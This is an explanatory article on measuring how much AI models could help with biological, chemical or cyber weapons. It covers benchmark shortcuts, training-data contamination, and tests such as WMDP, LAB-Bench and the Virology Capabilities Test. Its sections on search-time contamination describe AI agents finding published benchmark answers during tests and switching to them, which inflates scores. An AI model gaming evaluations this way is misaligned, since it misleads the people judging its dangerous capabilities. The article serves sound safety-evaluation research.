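# Separating recall from reasoning when measuring dangerous capability uplift

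## What is uplift, and where can it come from?

In AI safety testing, uplift means how much better people, or a system, do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. The term is used mostly in discussions of misuse, where the concern is that a chatbot might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. Developers test for uplift before they release a model, and the results affect what they release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research written with guidance from over 100 experts, reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

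These tests usually produce a single score. A model can get the same score by repeating facts it learned in training, working through documents someone gives it, or running searches or software. A safeguard that works against one of these may do little about the others.

### Where a model keeps information

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Developers build one by running it over training data, a very large collection of documents mostly from the internet, and adjusting its weights whenever it makes errors. The weights are the numbers that set how strongly the model's internal units influence one another. Whatever the finished model retains from the documents is stored in these weights, not in a separate copy of the documents.

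The context is the text the model can read while it answers: the question, any instructions, any attached documents and whatever the model has written so far. Adding a document to the context doesn't change the model's weights, but fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, does. An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps, for instance by running a search, reading the results, then writing and running code. The results of each step enter its context.

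Developers also differ in whether they release their models' weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or fine-tune it without the developer being able to monitor them. A company that keeps its weights closed runs the model on its own servers and gives customers access through a website or programming interface, where the company can watch for misuse and refuse requests.

### Uplift is a comparison

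Suppose a fraction p₀ of people succeed at a task without the model and a fraction p₁ succeed with it. Uplift can be measured as the difference, p₁ − p₀, or as the ratio, p₁ / p₀. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes the ratio as the primary measure because it has no units and so can be compared across tasks.

The difference and the ratio between two success rates can rank the same results in opposite order. If 2% of people finish a task with a search engine and 10% finish it once they also have a model, the difference is 8 percentage points and the ratio is 5. If the figures are 40% and 80%, the difference is 40 points and the ratio is only 2. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should raise a safety concern, and only the first case meets it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in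 Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) requires, among other things, a gain of at least 10% of the scale, and only the second case meets that requirement. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Neither rule is wrong, because the difference tracks how many extra attempts succeed and the ratio tracks how far a barrier has dropped. But a ratio of 5 is impossible once more than 20% of people succeed without the model, so a test that easy can never meet the ratio threshold.

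When nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small study, the result also deserves some suspicion, because even if the true success rate without the model were 26%, all ten people in a group of ten would fail about one time in twenty.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several inconsistent uses of "uplift". The research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, and the UK's AI safety institute applies it to harmful use by bad actors. OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, applies it to improvement from one version of a model to the next. The paper recommends "treatment effect" instead, because access to a model can also make people worse at a task and "uplift" implies a gain. It also describes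 "baseline" as ambiguous, since some studies use it for the same people's earlier score and others for a separate group without the model. Comparing people with their own earlier score cannot show what the model caused, because they may improve with practice anyway.

The baseline for uplift is the performance people reach with the resources they would otherwise have, so measured uplift depends heavily on which resources are chosen. If any search engine can answer a question in a minute, a model that answers it provides large uplift over no help at all but almost none over internet access. Gupta and colleagues found this gap in practice when they had volunteers draw up plans in four weapons domains. Specialists judged the model's instruction to be expert-level in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the domain. Yet plans made with the model were materially better than those of people with ordinary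 internet access in only one domain, which suggests that expert-sounding output is weak evidence of uplift on its own.

Researchers can use an expert baseline to test whether a novice with a model can stand in for a specialist. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared biology novices who had access to several models with novices and experts who had only the internet. The assisted novices were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only novices, and they beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison with experts is looser because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the study describes the novices as having ample time.

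The right baseline depends on who might do harm. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the definition of uplift should follow from an explicit risk model that specifies the actor, their skill and their resources. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, add that more skill can raise or lower uplift. Someone with basic university training in biology may gain more than a complete novice because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. A well-funded state laboratory may gain little in relative terms because it already has so much.

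Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend that every study test the model alone, alongside people with ordinary tools and people with the model. Without the model-alone condition, researchers can't tell whether a person and a model achieved something together or the person merely passed on the model's answer. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models alone often outscored the novices using them, so the measured uplift partly reflects how well those novices used the models.

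For a long virology task in that study, the researchers gave participants in both groups the key published paper. They note that this probably shrank the measurable uplift, because participants had to interpret the paper but didn't have to find it. The comparison therefore left out one possible source of uplift, which is help from a model that knows the paper or can locate it.

### Recall, reading and tools

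A model can reach a correct answer in three ways. Recall is producing an answer from information stored in the model's weights during training. Reasoning over provided materials is working out an answer from documents, data or code supplied during the task. Tool use is getting or checking an answer by running searches, code or specialist software.

Two test formats follow from this. In a closed-book test, the model sees only the question. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes this as testing "parametric memory only", where parameters are a model's weights and similar learned numbers. In an open-book test, the model also receives relevant material or may search for it. Searching involves two of the categories, since running the search is tool use and interpreting the results is reasoning over materials.

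A score alone cannot show where correct answers came from. Suppose three apprentices in a bicycle shop each diagnose the same ten faults, including a chain that slips under hard pedalling. The first works from memory, knowing that a slipping chain usually means a worn chain and worn sprockets. The second has never met the fault but finds the symptom in the repair manual and follows the reasoning there. The third measures the chain with a wear gauge and finds that it has stretched too far. Each diagnoses eight of the ten faults correctly. To tell them apart, the owner has to change the conditions. Locking away the manual, for example, would sharply lower the second apprentice's score but leave the other two unchanged.

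Recall and reasoning are harder to separate in real cases, and even in the shop example. The apprentice with the manual has to know what a sprocket is and which chapter to open, and the one with the gauge has to know where it goes and what the reading means. Experiments on recall and on reasoning have found that the two are also entangled in language models.

Reasoning can help a model recall facts, even when a question needs no deduction. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested models that can answer either directly or after writing out their reasoning, using closed-book questions that mostly needed a single fact. When the researchers drew up to 100 answers to each question, reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions that Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, got right at least once on one of the tests. Some of the benefit came from the extra computation alone.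 On that same test, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 20.6% of questions right on the first try when answering directly, and 26.2% when its reasoning was replaced with the repeated phrase "Let me think." Most of the benefit came from related facts that the model wrote down before answering. A closed-book test with reasoning switched off can therefore miss facts that are stored in the model's weights.

Reading draws on memory. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, wrote 12 questions for each, and then made versions with invented names, dates and numbers. The logic of every question stayed the same, and the document still contained everything needed to answer it. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, all nine models did worse with the invented versions, by up to 15.7 percentage points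 on one type of question. Models that failed on an invented document seldom gave the real-world answer, so they were rarely skipping the document and reciting the famous answer. Familiarity seems to make a text easier to process in some more general way. GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0 points both on reasoning questions and on questions whose answer the text states outright, which suggests that the difficulty begins with reading, before any reasoning.

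So subtracting a model's closed-book score from its open-book score measures how much the materials helped, given the knowledge the model already had to interpret them, rather than the share due to reasoning.

### Why the source matters for safeguards

Chan and colleagues list the main protections that developers have tried, several of which target knowledge. Data filtering removes documents on a hazardous subject before training, and unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. Both act on recall, like wiping one apprentice's memory of chain faults in the bicycle shop but leaving the manual on the shelf and the gauge in the drawer. Access control instead limits who may use a model, a capability or a source of information.

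However, the entanglement of recall and reasoning could make the safeguards more effective. If a model needs background knowledge to understand a technical paper, removing facts could weaken its reading as well as its recall. The experiment with invented names gives only a hint of how much, because its models still had all their general concepts, whereas a model with a whole subject filtered out might lack those too.

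A model that can recall a fact does not necessarily provide uplift. If the fact is on the first page of any search, deleting it from the weights would lower the model's closed-book score but hardly change what a person with internet access can do. Recall could add to what that person can do when the facts are scattered or hard to recognise as relevant.

The question to test is therefore how much of its performance on a hazardous task a model keeps when its weights lack the facts but it can still use documents and tools. The test should also measure how much of the remaining performance is uplift over what people could do without the model.

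Researchers use four kinds of test to estimate uplift. Multiple-choice questions are cheap to run and easy to grade, and five of the eight task sets that Zhang and colleagues used are multiple-choice. Long written tasks ask for an explanation or a plan, which specialists grade. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal, such as producing a working piece of code, and are graded on the result. Trials with people compare volunteers who have a model with volunteers who do not. Only these trials measure a person's uplift directly, but they are slow and expensive, which helps explain why fixed question sets dominate. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of eight companies' practice, found that publicly described benchmarks were the most common biological tests in recent model reports. It also found that models quickly reached the top of these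 benchmarks' range, and that the benchmarks nearly always leave out many of the complications of real work. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests, computer-based tasks and laboratory studies, because a model that helps a great deal with analysis on a screen may help much less with laboratory work.

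## When is a high test score not a sign of knowledge?

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is one of the most widely used tests of hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,668 four-option questions, of which 1,273 cover biology, 408 cover chemistry and the rest cover cybersecurity. WMDP is a proxy benchmark, which means it tests less hazardous knowledge or skill as a stand-in for the hazardous kind. Because a public list of truly dangerous questions would help attackers, academics and consultants wrote questions about topics that lead up to the dangerous material, lie close to it or form one part of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

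According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. High scores are now common. GPT-4 answered 82% of the biology questions correctly in 2024, and the four open-weight models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) scored between 78% and 86%. Developers still use the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes results on the chemistry questions, with a warning that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate an operational chemical-weapons capability.

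These warnings concern whether knowledge makes a model dangerous. A high score may also not show knowledge, for three reasons. The wording of the options may reveal the right one (an answer-format shortcut). The training data may contain the test questions or their solutions (contamination). A model with search access may find a published answer during the test (solution lookup).

### Guessing from the options

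Random guessing on a four-option question succeeds 25% of the time, but question writers often leave cues that help test takers beat that rate. The correct option has to be true, so writers tend to qualify and explain it, while a wrong option can be short. Suppose a question asks why bread dough rises, and the options are "heat", "salt", "water" and "yeast ferments sugars in the flour and releases gas that the dough traps". Someone who has never baked would probably choose the last.

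Models can learn patterns in the answer options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes training a small model (roughly 500 million parameters) on the options alone. The model still beat chance on new questions from MMLU, a popular test of general academic knowledge. The same training failed on tests with ten options per question.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether WMDP's biology questions can be answered without knowledge of biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three language models shown only the answer options, without the questions, chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. The highest score came from Llama 3.3, whose training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP's release, so leaked questions probably don't explain its score.

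All three models chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been correct on only about 179. This overlap suggests that something about those questions makes them easy to guess.

In one of two repaired versions of the test, O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 guessable questions and kept the other 868. A model they had trained on ordinary data scored 53% on the full set, 73% on the guessable questions and 43% on the rest, so the guessable questions had raised its total by about ten points. Its 43% is well above chance, which suggests that it had learned some of the biology. Two models they had trained on data without most of the relevant documents scored 49% and 57% on the guessable questions, but only 34% to 35% on the others.

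For the other version, they stopped the model from comparing options. The model receives the question and a single candidate answer, and the researchers calculate how probable the model's weights make that answer. They repeat this for all four answers and count the most probable one as the model's choice. A long answer would normally be at a disadvantage, because its probability is a product of many numbers below one. The researchers therefore correct for length. For an answer of n tokens (words or pieces of words), the score is

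(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | question and earlier tokens),

which is the average log-probability per token. This method can't handle questions that make sense only with every option in view, such as those with an "all of the above" option. Dropping 197 of these left 1,076 questions.

Scoring answers separately makes the test harder, because the model can't rule out wrong options by comparing them, so a lower score doesn't come only from the loss of shortcuts. Removing every guessable question may also remove some that knowledge helped to answer. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gave 12 models the options alone and studied the reasoning that some of them wrote out. Sometimes the models relied on a superficial cue, such as picking the "messiest" number. More often they recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements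 or inferred the missing question. On a school science test, when models tried to infer the question, their guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases where they chose the right answer and 9% of the cases where they chose a wrong one.

A model's written reasoning does not always show how it reached its answer, although these samples passed three standard checks. When the options are one true statement and three false ones, a biologist could also choose correctly without seeing the question. Scores on the full WMDP biology set therefore probably overstate what models know, and scores on the 868-question set may understate it.

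*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter criterion, counting a question as having a shortcut only if models choose correctly from the options alone and also fail to infer what the question was. Its audit of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks also found that repairs can introduce new faults. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has extra wrong options written by a language model. Scores fell, but the lower scores are not necessarily more accurate, because some of the new options were implausible and some questions ended up with more than one correct answer.

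### Test questions in the training data

Contamination usually happens by accident. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, lists three ways test questions get into training data: web pages that quote them, artificial training text built from them, and public datasets that include the test itself. A model trained on this text learns to predict the answer that follows each question, and can later reproduce that answer without working it out.

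Learning from a question's source is different from memorising a leaked question. Li and colleagues acknowledge that many WMDP biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in models' training data. A model that answers from such a paper is recalling a fact, which is what a closed-book test measures, even if the model has memorised the fact without understanding it. A leaked question also teaches a fact that a user could get from the model. But the questions are a sample of a much larger subject, and a model that has memorised them may know little of the rest.

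The standard check for contamination is to search the training data for runs of consecutive words that also occur in a test, then delete the matching documents. The search in *K2-Horizon* finds shared runs of eight tokens, extends each match as far as possible, and scores how much of the question, the answer and any accompanying passage appears in the document. The report states that this search will not find paraphrased or translated questions. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a large translated training set, adds that translated questions can still inflate scores.

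Training data can contain many paraphrases of test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the open training data of the model Olmo 3 for documents that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set from programming competitions. None of the standard overlap checks they ran removed more than 6.5% of these documents.

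Some developers have responded with checks that compare meaning. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a method that shortlists training documents that are similar to test questions, partly by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. A language model then judges each pair. This can catch paraphrases, but not those that the shortlist leaves out or the model fails to recognize. Like every overlap check, it requires the training data, which outsiders seldom have.

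Benchmark creators can put a unique sequence of characters, often called a canary string, in their files so that developers can search for it and exclude any document containing it. The method depends on everyone who copies the test keeping the string. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found many copies of benchmarks online without it, including some from which people had removed it, in *Search-Time Data Contamination*.

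Creators can also keep their questions private, which prevents direct copying but doesn't stop a model from training on similar questions. Spiesberger and colleagues split a reasoning test called MuSR in half and trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of one half. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, including the one whose questions the model had never seen in any form. In a more realistic experiment, they mixed in reworded questions at the rate they estimated for real training data, about 4 in 10,000 documents. Scores on unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. The gains mostly didn't carry over to related tests, which suggests that the model had learned patterns specific to one test instead of a general skill. This evidence is weak for MuSR, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the comparison test, where a small gain would have been hard to see.

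These experiments used reasoning and programming tests, where one method can solve many questions. A leaked fact about one virus might help much less with a question about another, so private questions may work better for tests of factual knowledge. However, private tests limit outside research, which is partly why Li and colleagues published WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues could audit its answer options only because they had the questions.

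Questions newer than a model's training data offer stronger protection, because the model can't have trained on them. This protection expires as models are trained on later data. For example, training data that extends past March 2024 may include WMDP. The check also relies on the developer's stated cut-off date, and a new question may repeat an old one in substance.

Another check is to reword the questions, which should lower a model's score if it has memorised their exact wording. But in the MuSR experiment, training on reworded questions helped about as much as training on exact copies, so a model can benefit from contamination without depending on the wording. A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean the model had memorised the answers. In Tighidet and colleagues' experiment with invented names, models did worse on altered documents even though they had rarely been reciting the original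 answers.

Outsiders can also look for signs of memorisation in the model itself, for instance by checking whether it answers some questions with unusual confidence. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such detectors in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. They trained a model on half of the questions from six benchmarks, with worked solutions, and measured how well each detector could distinguish those questions from the other half. One detector ranked a seen question above an unseen one 89% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

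Wang and colleagues then trained the model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on questions from outside the benchmarks. The detectors generally became weaker, but the contaminated model still averaged 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model given the same kinds of training without the leaked questions. When they instead contaminated strong reasoning models as the last step of training, most detectors did little better than guessing. A clean result from these detectors is therefore weak evidence that a model has not seen a test.

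### Looking up the answer during the test

A model that has never seen a test can still find its answers online. Han and colleagues studied this by running three search agents from the company Perplexity on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 expert-written questions; SimpleQA, which asks for short facts; and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. They recorded every web page the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if one of those pages was a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models.

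The agents found published answers to about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of GPQA questions. Sometimes an agent worked out its own answer, then found the published one and switched to it. On HLE, two of the agents were more accurate on these contaminated questions than on the others, by over 10 points for one and 20 for the other. The gap could have arisen because the contaminated questions were easier, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran them again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. Because so few questions were contaminated, the effect on the total HLE score is at most half a percentage point.

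Blocking one site does not remove every leak. When the researchers limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell but stayed well above scores without search. The decline suggests that pages about the benchmarks had raised scores, although the date filter was incomplete. Much of the remaining benefit may come from legitimate research. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, so retrieval rates also depend heavily on the search tool.

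The web address of a page is a crude sign of lookup, because the page may not contain the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, checked the retrieved text for the answer itself. They tested an agent called Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions. On MedQA, which comes from medical licensing exams, the agent scored 88% when a search returned suspicious addresses and 93% when none did, perhaps because it searched more on hard questions. Finding the answer had a much clearer effect on MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions, where the agent found answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its working answer was correct 19% of the time just before it found the answer and 79% of the time on the next step, counting steps with no working answer as wrong.

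Wang and colleagues estimate that lookup inflates scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 biomedical questions from HLE. But the agent found explicit answers to only three of those questions, which could add about two percentage points at most, so the 4% figure is better read as an upper limit.

Neither study tested WMDP, but its questions and answers are public, so a WMDP score from an agent with open web access would have the same weakness. Hacking challenges with published solutions have a similar problem.

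### When a model has seen the question and can also solve it

A model may find a question's answer online even when it could have answered correctly without it. Wang and colleagues ran Google's Gemini Deep Research on 100 MedQA questions. It visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of them and scored 99%. With search turned off, it scored 97%. It made only three errors without search, so it answered at least 57 of those 60 questions correctly without looking anything up. Han and colleagues found that GPQA scores also barely changed when they turned search off. Solution lookup can't explain the scores without search, but contamination in training could, since both benchmarks were public long before the tests.

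Suppose a skilled model answers 90% of unseen questions correctly and an unskilled one answers 25%. A correct answer to an unseen question is then 3.6 times as likely to come from the skilled model. If the question has been exposed and both models have memorised the answer, both will almost always be right, so the ratio is close to 1 and a correct answer is almost no evidence of skill. Exposed questions should therefore leave an estimate of the model's ability unchanged. Counting them as failures in a test of dangerous capability could make a capable model look safe.

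Researchers can find out whether exposure mattered by removing it and testing again, as Han and colleagues did by blocking a website. Removing it from training is much more expensive because the model has to be retrained. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) examined whether contamination explained why one method of selecting training data produced higher scores than random selection. The researchers deleted every document that shared a run of 13 words with a test, which was 0.13% of the collection, and retrained a 1.34-billion-parameter model from scratch. The advantage remained, so copied test questions had not caused it. The paper concludes that this rules out contamination, but a search for 13-word runs would have missed most paraphrases.

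Retraining the largest models for such a check would be far too expensive. Comparing a model's scores on exposed and unexposed questions is cheaper, but the two groups may differ in difficulty. In the CodeForces data that Spiesberger and colleagues examined, easier problems were more likely to have a duplicate in the training data. A model that remembered none of them would therefore still have scored higher on the exposed group.

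## What changes when the model may consult sources?

Some published biological and chemical tests give the model only a question, some add a document, and others let the model search the web. Each protocol supports different conclusions, but scores from different protocols can appear under the same test name.

When a model sees only the question, as in WMDP, a high score means that its weights hold enough to answer without help, provided that shortcuts and leaked questions can't explain the result. Anyone who downloaded such a model could use it offline. The score doesn't separate recall from reasoning or show whether a search engine would have done as well. A low score means only that the model fails unaided, which is weak evidence that a finished product is safe, because many chatbots can search the web.

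A low score is more informative when the tester supplies the right document, because it can't be the result of a failed search. Unless the question is faulty, the model must have struggled to read the document or reason about it. A high score shows that the model can use material someone else has found, though background knowledge may also have contributed, as it seems to have done in Tighidet and colleagues' experiment with invented names.

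When a model can search the web, a high score shows that the model and its search tool can together answer the questions, which is close to what a user would experience. The answers could have come from the model's weights, from real research or from a published copy of the test. A low score is reassuring about that system, although a better search tool might raise the score. Researchers learn most by running the same questions with and without access to sources, as O'Brien and colleagues did with models trained on filtered data.

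### LAB-Bench and buried information

The research organisation FutureHouse released LAB-Bench (the Language Agent Biology Benchmark) in 2024 to measure how useful a model is to a researcher. Its multiple-choice questions cover everyday biology research tasks, such as finding facts in papers, reading figures, correcting laboratory protocols and looking up database entries. AI companies later adopted parts of it as safety tests.

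Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) introduce *LABBench2*, a new version of an earlier test, with more than 1,900 tasks. When a question was about a figure, the original test showed the model that figure. They call this somewhat unrealistic, because a researcher would find the figure inside a paper. The new test includes three versions of the task for each of 101 figures and 100 tables. The model receives an image of the figure or table in the first version, the whole paper in the second, and only the question in the third, where it has to find the paper itself.

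Scores fell when the model received the paper instead of the image, and fell again when it had to find the paper. These drops help show which steps cause failures. For example, if a model answered 80 of 100 questions from the image, 65 from the paper and 35 when it had to search, roughly 15 failures would come from locating the figure within the paper and another 30 from finding the paper. Laurent and colleagues conclude that better reasoning alone would not close the gap.

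Without tools, the model can answer the search version only if it already knows the paper. Laurent and colleagues ran their tasks both with and without web search and code. Tools helped most with questions about the text of papers, patents and clinical trials, which suggests that the models had not memorised most of those answers. Scores on supplementary files also rose, but stayed well below scores on the main text of papers. Questions about specialist databases remained among the hardest even with tools.

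The question writers, who held PhDs or were working towards them, had to write questions that could be answered only from the chosen source. For example, a paper's main text should not be enough to answer a question about one of its figures. The database questions cover obscure details, partly to prevent models from answering with knowledge from training. Most of this information is public but hard to find, so LAB-Bench and its successor are better tests of searching and reading than of knowledge that people rarely write down.

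Accuracy on the new test was 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the original, depending on the model and the type of task. Having to search explains only part of this drop, because Laurent and colleagues also replaced multiple-choice questions with open ones and made many tasks harder.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) tests knowledge that is hard to find online. According to SecureBio, the nonprofit behind it, the test has 322 questions about practical work in virology laboratories, with a focus on working out why an experiment has failed. The questions cover fundamental, visual and tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down. Epoch AI says the test's developers wanted questions that were relevant to real work and that nobody could answer by searching the internet.

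VCT is a proxy benchmark because it leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists 279 questions in it, so more than one version may be in use. Of these, 172 need images, and the Beam results cover only the other 107. Experts scored 21.1% on the text questions, close to their average on the full test, so images are probably not the main reason experts find the test hard.

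SecureBio recommends giving a list of statements with each question and counting an answer only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one. With five statements, a random guess succeeds about one time in 32, compared with one in four on WMDP. Choosing the longest option also helps much less when several may be correct. Epoch AI reports that this format is harder for models than either single-answer or open questions.

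A model's training data can contain an answer that a search engine won't find. A remark in an old thesis or forum thread may never appear in search results, but a model trained on it could recall it or combine it with other facts. VCT therefore can't separate recall from reasoning. But a correct answer on VCT is less likely to be one that an ordinary search would have found, which matters more for uplift.

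Virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. A model that answers from the question alone is at a disadvantage against them, so if it scores higher, it has drawn something from its weights that the specialists neither knew nor found online in the time they had. The model might do considerably better with the same internet access, but this comparison doesn't test that.

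The comparison has other weaknesses. SecureBio notes that experts often answer only some of a test's questions, so the human and model averages may cover different ones. The strict scoring can also turn a lead on individual judgements into a larger lead on VCT. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the time, independently, gets the whole question right only 22% of the time, while someone who does so 90% of the time gets it right 59% of the time.

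### What recent system cards allow

Developers publish system cards, which describe a new model and its safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) states that the model had search and research tools in knowledge-based tests, which appear to include VCT. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports VCT results but does not state whether the model had tools. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved without the Codex harness, software that lets the model work as an agent.

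| Who answered | Material allowed | VCT score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialties | Internet | 22.1% | Epoch AI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Search and research tools, apparently | 57.4% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not stated with the result | 58% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No Codex harness | About 54% | SecureBio |

We can't infer the effect of search from the three model scores, which are within about four points of one another. The models differ, and even the software that runs the test can shift a score by that much. When Anthropic updated its version of VCT, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these changes meaningful. Measuring what search adds would require running the same model on the same software, with and without search.

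The amount of computation matters too. OpenAI's card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for the life sciences, lists results for GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs with roughly ten times the computing budget. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat the standard GPT-5.5 on every listed test except one on virology troubleshooting. OpenAI notes that it did not train GPT-Rosalind-5.5 specifically on virology, so performance on that test may depend more on knowledge of virology than on general skill in biology.

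Anthropic also allows tools in its long-form virology tasks, in which an agent works through a complex design problem. Claude Mythos Preview scored 81% and 94% on the two tasks, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 81% and 87%. Anthropic treats scores above 80% as notable. Without matching tool-free runs, these scores can't show how much the tools contributed.

A closer comparison appears in OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025). OpenAI worked with SecureBio to run VCT and three other biology tests on gpt-oss, an open-weight model, with and without browsing. The paper cites earlier OpenAI work in which browsing substantially raised scores on biological risk tests. Versions of gpt-oss with extra biology training scored, on average, about three to five points above DeepSeek R1, a rival open-weight model, with browsing.

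Wallace and colleagues warn that they did not give the rival models the same extra training or tools in their other tests, so those comparisons understate what the rivals could do. To compare the released models more fairly, they also tested gpt-oss without browsing, and at least one other open-weight model scored about as well on most of the tests.

### Epoch AI's criticism

In June 2025, Epoch AI argued that the companies' existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It considers VCT much more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench because VCT tests practical knowledge that would matter in work with animal viruses. WMDP's questions, by contrast, often resemble those in a science quiz.

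One of Epoch AI's complaints is about ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench in which a model has to find a mistake planted in a public laboratory protocol. Planted mistakes may not resemble real ones, and someone who wanted to follow the protocol could read the correct version. A high score might therefore reflect real troubleshooting skill but be weak evidence of uplift.

Epoch AI also notes that written tests don't measure manual skill or access to a laboratory, which some sceptics regard as the main obstacles. It thinks they may overstate the importance of manual skill, since some tacit knowledge can be put into words. It still judges that Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the tests could not rule out a serious risk.

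Like Li and colleagues, Epoch AI trusts a low score more than a high one. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, give a reason to doubt low scores too. A model might fail 75% of a test's questions but correctly answer the 25% that together explain how to complete one dangerous task, so its average score would understate the risk. This is a problem for any test that samples a wide subject without grouping its questions by task.

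Ackerman and colleagues instead derive their questions from the tasks an attacker would face, including planning tasks that need no biology. They aim to use only questions that ordinary search tools can't answer, but they add that a model would also provide uplift if it found or combined public information much faster than a person could. A test that excludes everything searchable would miss this kind of uplift.

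Some later work addresses Epoch AI's concerns. Laurent and colleagues' new test uses longer protocols, including some unpublished ones whose correct versions nobody can look up, but the mistakes are still inserted deliberately. The Mythos Preview card drops tests that earlier models had already saturated, and Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill.

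Anthropic still uses the experts' 22.1% as its threshold for a notable VCT score, although Claude Opus 4.6 had already scored 48.3%. Epoch AI had objected when an earlier Anthropic card called VCT saturated because a model had passed the experts. The best score was then only 43.8%, so there was plenty of room for improvement. The threshold can show that a model has passed the experts, but it can't distinguish between recent models that are all far above it.

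### Chemistry

There is much less evidence on chemical weapons. WMDP has about a third as many questions on chemistry as on biology, and Epoch AI considered the chemistry questions largely saturated by mid-2025. Laurent and colleagues list two other public tests. ChemBench covers general chemistry, and RxnBench tests whether a model understands reactions described in scientific papers. Neither directly measures help with weapons.

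Of the seven evaluations for chemical and biological weapons listed in Anthropic's Mythos Preview card, only red teaming covers chemistry. In red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and then rate it. Two chemical weapons specialists took part, and the card describes their findings as similar to those of the biologists. The biological exercise involved more than a dozen experts, and biology also had automated tests and trials with volunteers.

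In tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts found its help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third rated it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. With so few ratings, one person can change the overall impression. Participants could generally use the model with web search, so their ratings don't measure what it could recall without searching.

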